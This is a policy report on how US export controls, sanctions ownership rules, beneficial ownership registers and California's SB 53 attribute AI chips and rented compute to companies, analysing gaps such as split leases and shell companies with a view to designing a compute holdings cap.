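The rule counted rented chips against the country where they were located or the cloud company that owned them, not against the customer. For example, a Brazilian AI developer might want to rent 20,000 H100s. If a local cloud company without an authorization imported them, they would use up 40% of Brazil's allocation. If the developer rented them in Brazil from Microsoft, and Microsoft had a universal authorization, they would count toward Microsoft's 7% limit. If the developer rented them in Texas, no quota would apply. None of these rentals would reduce the developer's own small-order allowance.

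BIS acknowledged in its public guidance that different companies may own a data center's building, own the chips, guard the site, secure the data and use the compute. It chose to have the owner of the chips apply for the authorization and name the other companies involved. If a separate company operated the chips, that company needed an authorization too. Holders of a national authorization also had to give BIS a list of their customers, but the rule did not require them to report how much capacity each customer rented.

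The rule restricted the training of large models for certain customers. It created an export control on the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless an openly published model was already as capable. An authorized company needed permission to train such a model outside the allied countries, or to rent out capacity for training one to a customer headquartered outside them. It could fine-tune an existing model there without permission if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. The rule did not restrict running finished models for customers.

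Buyers of chips in allied countries had to certify that they would follow a similar restriction on rentals. BIS also added a "red flag" for cloud companies in general, a warning sign that obliges an exporter to look more closely. It applied when a cloud company helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the allied countries. The cloud company should then ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

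To comply, a cloud company would need to know roughly what its largest customers were doing. Patel and colleagues expected clouds to start tracking the use of clusters of more than about 10,000 GPUs, which they thought would effectively end confidential computing at that scale. The duty depended on a per-run threshold, so it didn't limit how much capacity a customer could rent. These provisions also didn't require anyone to add up what one customer rented from several clouds. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese companies such as ByteDance could continue renting from American clouds, and they took this to be a deliberate way of keeping those companies dependent on the United States.

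### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS justified the rule by citing assessments by US intelligence and homeland security agencies that advanced AI models in the wrong hands could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in BIS's announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. He also warned that adversaries might get around the existing controls.

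The quotas addressed smuggling indirectly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets them as an admission that BIS could not police every data center, so it tried to reduce the global surplus of chips that might end up in China. The ceilings for authorized companies were instead meant to keep clusters abroad about 12 months behind the largest ones BIS expected, according to a leaked draft described in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked*.

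The limits served these aims only in part. At 30% utilization, 1,698 H100s would take more than six years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the small-order allowance was harmless by itself. A full country allocation could complete the same run in under 80 days, so limits on capacity alone would not have kept large training runs out of the middle group. That may be why BIS also restricted the runs themselves. The ceilings would also have become outdated quickly. The national ceiling for 2027 was less than a fifth of the capacity Epoch AI expects SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone to hold early that year.

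Friendly countries objected to their place in the middle group. Only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were on the list of allies, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that EU officials feared for their access to chips. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Singapore, with about 6 million. A uniform quota is simple to administer, but it allowed small countries more chips per person than large ones. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had been able to import chips freely, would have faced limits. The rule loosened restrictions on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had previously needed a license for any quantity.

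Another objection was that the rule favored the largest American cloud companies. Patel and colleagues called it "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their data complicates this slightly, since Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would have brought it close to the 7% limit and Oracle was far over the limits. The general point still holds, because a percentage limit allows more chips to a company with a larger fleet. They also expected that the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, because companies would move projects to allied countries or leave them to the American clouds. A holdings cap would probably aim to restrain the fleets of those same clouds.

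The most obvious gap was in the small-order exception. The ultimate-parent definition stopped a company from multiplying its allowance through subsidiaries, but unrelated buyers could still act together. Thirty separate companies using their full allowances could import as many chips in one year as the country allocation allowed over three years. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei has used complicated networks of shell companies to buy restricted chips and equipment, and they expected BIS to be caught unprepared again.

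CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains why BIS would have struggled to catch a company that had used up its allowance and asked another with allowance left to place the order. BIS relied on each recipient to certify that it was within its own allowance. The exception did not allow recipients to pass chips on within a country, but sellers usually cannot see what happens to chips after delivery. To prevent this, the rule at most required paperwork, such as advance notice to BIS of shipments totaling 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

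CSIS also predicted that companies would rush to claim the country allocations. Because many companies drew on one quota, each had a reason to reserve a place by applying before its purchase plans were final. The rule did not explain how BIS would choose between applicants when too little remained for all of them. A cap with a separate account for each company avoids that problem, but requires the regulator to determine which companies to count as one.

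### Two years on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the agency calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Because BIS never enforced the quotas, there is no record of how companies would have rearranged their orders or ownership to fit them, and criticisms of the rule's gaps rest on its text and on experience with earlier export controls.

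The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. Later in May, BIS issued guidance confirming that the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applied, wherever the company receiving the chips was located.

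BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in a new rule on remote access to chips. According to Gayed, BIS removed the country allocations, the small-order exception, the data center authorizations and the control on model weights. The new rule kept the test of headquarters and ultimate parent, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, and also applied it to data center customers.

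## Chinese companies' overseas rentals and the US remote access rule of 2026

US export controls restricted purchases of advanced AI chips by Chinese-owned companies in any country, but until November 2026 they did not stop the same companies from renting the chips. A Chinese developer that could not buy 10,000 H100s for its own data center in Malaysia could lease 10,000 in a Malaysian company's data center.

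The gap came from BIS's view of what an export is. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer on how its rules apply, that the rules do not cover supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar position on software. BIS saw no export when a foreign customer used a program on an American server, as long as the customer could not download it or receive its code. A customer who rents a chip also receives only the results, while the chip stays where it is.

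In effect, the controls attributed chips to the company that received them and to that company's parent. The tenant did not matter.

BIS first dealt with remote access more narrowly, in its January 2026 license terms for selling certain advanced chips to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). Buyers had to screen their own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The terms also limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. This numerical limit on compute applies to each product rather than each buyer, so one Chinese buyer could take the whole amount.

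### What is known about the rentals

Press reports describe several rentals in enough detail to test an attribution rule. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data center there, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. It first signed the rental through a subsidiary in Singapore. When suppliers began checking customers more closely, the data center asked it to sign through a local company, so it registered one in Malaysia with Malaysian directors.

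The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, with about 2,300 chips, for roughly $100 million. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was to use the chips remotely at a data center in Jakarta. The arrangement appears to have been lawful at the time because Indosat owned the chips and neither it nor the data center was Chinese.

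Larger Chinese companies rent abroad too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies. It cited people with knowledge of the projects but did not establish how many chips each company used.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that split off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023, is a much bigger and less clear case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion.

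More recent figures are higher but differ from each other. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links Huang to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. The two figures may measure different things, since the $12 billion covers Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia rather than sales to China.

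Whether anyone broke the law depends on what Megaspeed did with the chips and who ultimately owns it. Renting them to Chinese customers from a site in Southeast Asia was legal under the 2009 opinion, but moving them to China without a license was illegal. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers also needed a license to sell it advanced chips. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect the company of passing on chips, but these reports establish only that suspicion.

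Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson, writing on the same day, calls it Chinese. Under a test based on the ultimate parent, that difference could determine whether billions of dollars' worth of chips needed a license.

Two House committees are looking into the matter and interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2, 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs one of them, the House Select Committee on China, said afterwards that Teter could not give straight answers about Nvidia's dealings with companies linked to Alice Huang (*Moolenaar*, 2026). This is Moolenaar's characterization of the interview, and it does not establish where the chips went.

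### The license requirement

The remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, requires a license for certain exports of advanced chips and transfers of them within a foreign country. The requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Indirect access counts too, so a license is still required if the Chinese customer gets access to the data center through a reseller.

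In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

Reaching the threshold takes far fewer of the newest chips than of older ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that about 13,000 GB300s would exhaust a 790 million TPP allocation, which implies about 60,000 TPP per chip. About 200 GB300s, fewer than three racks of 72, would therefore reach the threshold. The 2,300 chips in Jakarta total roughly 90 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold. If the 2,400 chips in Malaysia were H100s, their total was about three times the threshold.

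Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $10 million to $20 million, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A data center operator would notice a customer of that size. At 30% utilization, the chips would perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in the year, so they would need 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

Smaller runs can produce strong models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. 758 H100s could do that work in about five months. BIS seems to have set the threshold low enough to cover serious model development, and well below the size of a frontier company's fleet.

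The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts to review rentals at the threshold and can approve any amount above it. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to the text of the bureau's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS treats direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies more strictly.

The rule leaves the 2009 opinion standing in part, because BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. It restricted the movement of chips according to who will use them, which gives it authority over chips that cross a border or change use abroad, but not over chips that stay in the United States. Large Chinese companies therefore appear to remain free to rent capacity in Texas under this provision, although the rule restricts the same rental in Johor.

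### Changes of use and existing customers

Under the remote access rule, if a data center starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a license. If the rule covered only the first sale, an operator could easily avoid it by importing chips for a local bank and renting them to a Chinese developer a year later. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even to a company that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

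US export law often exempts a foreign-made product from control if American parts make up a small enough share of its value. The rule also removes this exemption when the supplier knows about the restricted use, so building a chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt the chip.

Operators of data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS sees withholding future chips as its main way to pressure these operators. Chips already in place may not have moved or changed use since the rule began, which would make it harder to argue that their owners have exported or transferred anything. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals significant but contestable.

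Guidance that BIS issued in May 2026, before the new rule, complicates the treatment of existing sites. It covered data centers that had received chips without the required license. Until further notice, it did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using those chips. Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS did not define the phrase or say how long the tolerance would last. A Chinese company's subsidiary that owns chips in Malaysia might rely on the guidance to keep running them, but the new rule requires a license if the subsidiary uses them to supply its parent with more than 12 million TPP.

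### American companies and five countries

BIS paired the remote access provision with a new license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved, so a Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals now needs a license for its next H100s.

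Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if suppliers meet reporting conditions. Stan describes the reports as monthly. The exemption does not cover the remote access provision. Microsoft could therefore import H100s into Malaysia without a license, but its supplier would need one if the supplier knew that Microsoft planned to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance.

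The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in the same country. It also uses the ultimate-parent test to lift a restriction from companies whose parent is in the right country, whereas the controls on China use the test to impose one. A Singapore company might gain from being bought by an American one, so a regulator that grants exemptions based on the parent's country has to watch for companies that arrange to be bought for that purpose.

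### Whose capacity counts

The provision combines a use test, which attributes capacity to the customer who can run workloads on it, with a control test, which uses the customer's chain of ownership to determine whether it is Chinese. Among the rules covered so far, it comes closest to counting rented chips against the company that rents them.

BIS measures capacity at the data center and does not appear to keep a running total for each customer. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to access at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which are sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two campuses that a cloud company runs as one pool would count together, but two that belong to unrelated companies and share nothing would not.

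The following cases, which all involve Chinese customers and H100s, show the effect:

| Rental | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, 750 chips at one site | 11.9 million | no |
| One customer, 1,000 chips at one site | 15.8 million | yes |
| One customer, 500 chips at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million in total | yes |
| One customer, 750 chips at each of 15 unrelated sites | 11.9 million per site, 178 million in total | apparently not |
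| Ten unrelated customers, 100 chips each at one site | 1.6 million each, 15.8 million in total | unclear |
| One customer, 10,000 chips at one site for product recommendations | 158 million | no, exempt |

The customer with 15 leases holds 11,250 H100s, about 15 times the threshold. At 30% utilization, they can perform 10^26 operations in a year. Using all of them in one training run would be difficult, because chips in a large run constantly exchange updates, and connections between distant sites are slow. Connecting the sites might also make them "linked data centers", since the definition includes digital links, but the 15 operators might not know about one another.

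Most research does not require such connections. A developer can run separate experiments, copies of a finished model, or programs that generate synthetic data at each site. Counting compute by site therefore restricts one very large training run more than the many smaller workloads that a holdings cap would be meant to limit.

Operators can respond by changing their networks. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A company with four campuses could cut the links between them and rent 750 H100s at each to the same Chinese developer. The developer would then have 3,000 H100s without a license, provided BIS accepted that the sites were separate. The operator could no longer shift work between campuses, which is a real drawback but probably a tolerable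 one with a steady tenant on a long lease.

The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule handled purchases better, because it added up one ultimate parent's imports from all sellers. The remote access rule appears to have no similar total for rentals.

It is also unclear whether the rule would count the ten small customers separately or together. The rule's introduction refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" in an embargoed country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold in terms of the compute that a data center provides to such "companies", which could mean all of them together. On the second reading, a site could need a license because of ten unrelated startups. That might be a sensible way to control the total flow of compute to China, but under a cap on each company, it would count the chips rented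 by other tenants toward every tenant's total.

TPP measures speed, so a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a single day goes over the threshold, unless BIS averages capacity over a longer period. That customer gets 24,000 chip-hours, while a customer who rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold and gets about 6.6 million. A holdings cap would face the same problem with cloud rentals, which can rise and fall by the hour. Averaging over a month would smooth out brief peaks, but would also let a developer use its whole month's allowance in a few days.

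BIS has good reason to put the duty on suppliers, because it has little power over a developer in Beijing but can cut off a data center in Johor from its next shipment of Nvidia chips. A government that capped its own developers could order each of them to report every lease and add up the total. The failure to combine unrelated leases is therefore a weakness of this rule's design that a use test in a domestic cap could avoid.

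### What suppliers have to know

The license requirement depends on the supplier's knowledge, which US export rules define broadly to include awareness that something is highly likely. Officials can infer that awareness when a company ignores warning signs or avoids learning the facts, so an operator can't protect itself just by not asking who its tenants are.

Under the rule, data centers and chip exporters must also do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. An operator that asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers might still lack the knowledge that triggers the requirement. The Chinese company in the 2025 Malaysian case moved its lease from a Singapore subsidiary to a Malaysian company with local directors. Under the new rule, the ultimate parent would be the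 company that mattered, but someone at the data center would have to identify it.

Companies along the supply chain also differ in what they know about the eventual tenant. Nvidia might sell 5,000 chips to a server maker, which sells the servers to a Thai data center, which leases them to a cloud company that has not yet found customers. No one in the chain knows of a Chinese tenant at the time of sale, so the remote access provision does not require a license then. The requirement applies when the cloud company signs the tenant, and it then falls on a foreign company that already has the chips. The separate license for Thailand lets BIS review such a shipment earlier, but BIS has no equivalent check in most other countries outside China's group.

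A holdings cap would be too weak if it counted rented capacity only when the cloud company knew who was using it. Hidden capacity would count as zero, so a developer could gain room under the cap by making its leases harder to trace. The cap could instead hold the developer strictly liable for everything it uses, and consider the cloud company's knowledge only in deciding that company's own penalty. Identity checks would then help detect violations, but the developer's total would not depend on them.

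BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. The exemption could greatly benefit a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on choosing which videos to show. Without it, operators might need a license to run an ordinary shopping site.

Suppose a Chinese platform rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for recommendations, then assigns 10% of them to training a language model. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator now needs a license. To notice the change, the operator would have to know what a small part of a large fleet was doing. Invoices would look the same. Power use and network traffic might give some hints, but recommenders and chatbots run on similar hardware, as they do at Meta.

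The operator could ask for a written statement of use, reserve the right to inspect, or put the recommendation chips in a separate cluster with no fast connection to the rest. A separate cluster would be easier to check than individual workloads, though its chips could still train smaller models. More intrusive monitoring would expose a customer's code and data, which many legitimate customers would refuse.

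### Reactions and bills in Congress

Supporters see the rule as closing a gap that had made the purchase controls much less effective. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had exploited such loopholes for years. The supporters' argument is strong if the danger lies in what a developer can compute, because it then makes little difference whether the developer owns the chips.

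Early objections mostly concern how the government made the rule and how it will work. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented for a BIS rule. BIS will have to interpret a text that other agencies drafted, though the unusual authorship does not make the rule unsound.

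Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major implications for many industries and highlights the threshold and how sites are added up as subjects for comment. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, about four weeks before the deadline for existing services. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the effect on business and did not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

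Letting Chinese companies rent chips overseas also has a strategic rationale, which Patel and colleagues saw behind the Diffusion Rule. A company that rents chips depends on the data center's owner, and the United States can pressure that owner or cut off its chip supply, but it can't control chips inside China. Restricting rentals may also push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips and cause foreign data centers to lose Chinese customers. The remote access rule partly accommodates this argument, because case-by-case licensing lets BIS approve rentals that it would rather keep on American hardware.

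Some members of Congress want to put remote access controls in a statute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the main export control law to let the government regulate remote access to controlled items without relying on a shipment or a change of use abroad. In June Moolenaar backed another bipartisan bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

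Moolenaar continued to press for legislation. On November 12, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), he urged Congress to put bipartisan export controls into the year-end defense bill. The committee's *ICYMI* (2026) shows him still calling for Congress to act after the rule came out.

A statute would be harder to undo than an interim rule. A later administration could stop enforcing an interim rule by issuing a press release, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. A statute could also cover computing capacity that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to regulate remote access but would not set a limit on capacity, so BIS would still have to decide whether to add up what one customer rents from different providers.

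## Fifty percent rules and beneficial ownership registers

The AI Diffusion Rule attributed chips to a buyer's "ultimate parent" but did not specify how much of a company an owner needed to hold to be its parent. US sanctions law sets an ownership threshold of 50 percent. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not do business. A listed company could evade the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary with a different name, so OFAC extends them to companies in which listed parties own at least that share.

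### The Treasury's rule

Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), Americans must treat a company as listed if listed parties own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. The guidance also requires them to add together the stakes of different listed owners. Two listed businessmen who hold 30% and 20% of a shipping company therefore bring it under sanctions, even if they have no connection to each other.

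Indirect stakes count in full or not at all. Suppose A is on the list and owns half of B, and B owns half of C:

A's economic share of C = 50% × 50% = 25%

In an example OFAC uses, a listed party, A, owns half of B, and B owns half of C. Sanctions apply to C because A's stake makes B count as listed, and B's stake then makes C count as listed. The calculation starts afresh at each level, so sanctions would reach the last company in a chain of ten half-owned companies, although A's economic share of it would be less than 0.1%.

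Below 50%, the stake drops out. If listed parties own less than half of a company, Cleary Gottlieb explains, OFAC disregards whatever that company owns and does not pass a proportionate share up to them. The results can look strange next to the economic shares:

| Ownership and control | A's economic share of C | Does C count as listed? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C | 25% | yes |
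| A owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C | 49% | no |
| A owns 49% of B and 49% of C, and B owns 50% of C | 73.5% | no |
| A owns 10% of C and appoints its whole board | 10% | no |

In the third row, A has nearly three-quarters of the economic interest in C. But only A's direct stake of 49% counts, because B is not treated as listed.

The last row shows that control without ownership does not trigger the rule. OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may list them later, and Americans still may not deal with a listed person through a middleman. In 2014 OFAC also had broader tests, based on ownership or control, in certain programs such as those for Cuba and Sudan, but for most purposes it relies on the percentage. A bank can look up a percentage in a share register, but it may have to read a company's contracts to decide who controls it. However, a percentage is easier to get around,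 since an owner with 50% can sell 1% to a friend.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to which suppliers may not ship certain goods without a license. Until September 2025, the department applied the restrictions to a listed company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. Huawei alone had 131 subsidiaries outside the restrictions that summer, according to WireScreen data reported by The Wire China. To restrict a subsidiary, the department had to identify and list it individually, and the parent company could always register more.

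BIS adopted Treasury's 50% threshold in the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that exporters already checked for 50% ownership under sanctions law, so using the same number would limit the extra work. In its example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third, which owns half of a fourth. The restrictions apply to the third and fourth companies, although the listed companies' economic shares of the fourth are only 17.5% and 7.5%.

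A rule of this kind can cover many companies that a regulator has not named. WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the new rule covered, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the list. WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing that exporters need ownership data, but even a much lower count would be a large expansion.

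BIS also went further than Treasury: when several listed parties together own at least half of a company, the strictest restrictions on any of them apply to the whole company. In Cleary Gottlieb's example, a company is 45% owned by a party on a separate list of military end users and 10% owned by a party on the Entity List, and the 10% owner's broader restrictions apply. If a compute regulator copied this approach, a joint venture's chips might count in full against whichever partner had the least room under its cap, however small that partner's stake.

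Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and could be liable even for honest mistakes. An exporter that knew a listed party held a stake but couldn't establish its size had to get a license, unless it could resolve the doubt or use an exception. BIS treated significant minority stakes and shared directors as warning signs that called for further checks. A cap could use a similar presumption and count chips in full against a suspected parent until the parent documented its stake, so that it would gain nothing by hiding its ownership.

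In its notice suspending the rule (Federal Register, 2025), BIS estimated that a year without it would mean 245 fewer license applications. That figure is small compared with WireScreen's 20,000 entities, but it leaves out the cost of researching customers who turn out not to need a license and the sales exporters abandon because they can't be sure whether one is needed.

The rule extended restrictions from a listed company only to its subsidiaries. Kharon points out that it did not restrict a listed company's unlisted parent, so sister companies under the same parent were also unrestricted. A cap that counted only Google DeepMind and its subsidiaries would miss the rest of Google's compute. The regulator would have to find the ultimate parent and then add up the compute of everything below it.

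### Suspension in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it on November 10, 2025. Egan, Fisch and colleagues, in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, describe how the United States agreed to the suspension after trade talks with China, which in return suspended sweeping new export controls on rare earths. The suspension covered affiliates of listed companies from every country, although the deal was only with China.

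The rule was due to return automatically a year later. Days before that, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to January 10, 2027. China announced on November 9 that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the American extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement.

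The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because BIS separately requires a license for buyers with a Chinese parent. But it leaves little evidence of how companies would have rearranged their ownership. The rule was in force for only six weeks, so companies did not have time to reduce a listed owner's stake to 49%. Many also had no need to, because a temporary license let exporters continue many sales during that period to affiliates in allied countries and to joint ventures with companies from those countries.

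### Lower thresholds for beneficial owners

Under anti-money-laundering law, a company's beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control it. They often hold their shares through other companies, and the ownership threshold is usually well below 50%. The US Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. The regulations define a beneficial owner as any individual who "exercises substantial control" over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it (Dorsey & Whitney, 2022). This definition includes the 49% owner who escapes the sanctions rule, as well as a person who has no shares but makes the major decisions.

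American law uses the same percentage elsewhere, including in reviews of foreign investment. A foreign buyer has a "substantial interest" in a US business if it acquires a direct or indirect voting interest of 25% or more, according to eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*.

The European Union will apply new rules from July 10, 2027, according to Lexgo's *European Union* (2026). These also start at 25%, but they calculate indirect stakes by multiplying the shares along a chain of ownership, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) sets out. A person who owns half of company B, which owns half of company C, has exactly 25% of C and therefore qualifies. KG Legal notes that the older EU threshold was "above 25%", so an owner with exactly 25% did not meet it.

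JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls the multiplication a significant change. German practice, for instance, has required more than 50% at each level and has not allowed stakes to be multiplied, according to Deloitte Legal, so A's exact half of B would not be enough. Sanctions law would treat C as A's company, the new EU rules would record A as a 25% owner of C, and German practice would not link A to C through ownership.

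The EU method also adds up stakes that a person holds through separate chains. Someone with 15% of a data center company through one chain and 10% through another reaches the threshold.

Multiplication alone would miss some people who are clearly in charge. A person who owns 51% of B, which owns 30% of C, has an economic share of only 15.3% in C but can decide how B votes its 30%. Article 54 of the same regulation therefore includes people who control a company with a direct ownership interest in C. Article 53 defines control as the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. The European Commission can lower the ownership threshold to 15% for high-risk sectors.

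### What a register could show, and how far to trust it

A cap applies to companies, so knowing which people own shares in Google would not help much. A register of beneficial owners would be more useful for smaller companies that look unrelated. If one person owned thirty data center companies, each with its own allowance, an accurate register would reveal the connection. It would not reveal an agreement among thirty real owners to pool their chips, or a person who held 24% of each company and controlled none of them.

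The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standard against money laundering, tightened its requirements in March 2022. According to its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), countries must ensure that authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners.

The United States, by contrast, has since dropped beneficial ownership reporting for almost all companies. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, puts the number of companies that originally had to report at about 32 million. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, roughly 0.06% of the original number, but they do not have to report their American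 owners.

The U.S. Treasury announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that it would delete what Americans had already filed (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Bessent said this would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, objecting that criminals use shell companies to hide from the police and tax authorities (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). The exemption remains in force during the case, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

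A company formed in Delaware to own 100,000 AI chips therefore does not have to report its owners to this federal register. Banks must still ask who owns such a company when it opens an account, but each bank keeps that information itself. Even the original law exempted publicly traded companies, many other large businesses and the subsidiaries they fully controlled, so a compute regulator would have learned little from the register about the hyperscalers.

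Where registers exist, their accuracy is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of true owners to compare them with. Most of the available evidence is about whether anyone checks the entries. Britain opened a public register in 2016 but only began requiring the people named in it to verify their identities in November 2025. BIS cited opaque ownership structures and "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions" as reasons for extra checks under the Affiliates Rule. A compute regulator probably could not rely on existing registers to detect a company trying to hide its holdings.

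The regulator would have a much smaller job than the Treasury had, though, because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. It could ignore companies with only a few hundred chips and audit the remaining owners individually, with access to their shareholder agreements and loan contracts. It could also require chip sellers to refuse delivery to any large buyer that had not disclosed its owners.

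### Affiliates in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies an attribution rule based on control to AI developers. It defines an affiliate as a person (which includes a company) that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law places the most duties on "large frontier developers", which are developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

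Suppose a carmaker with $10 billion in revenue controls an AI lab with $100 million in revenue. The lab counts as large because the definition adds all of the carmaker's revenue to the lab's. It also adds revenue from the carmaker's other subsidiaries, so it covers the parents and sister companies that the Affiliates Rule left out.

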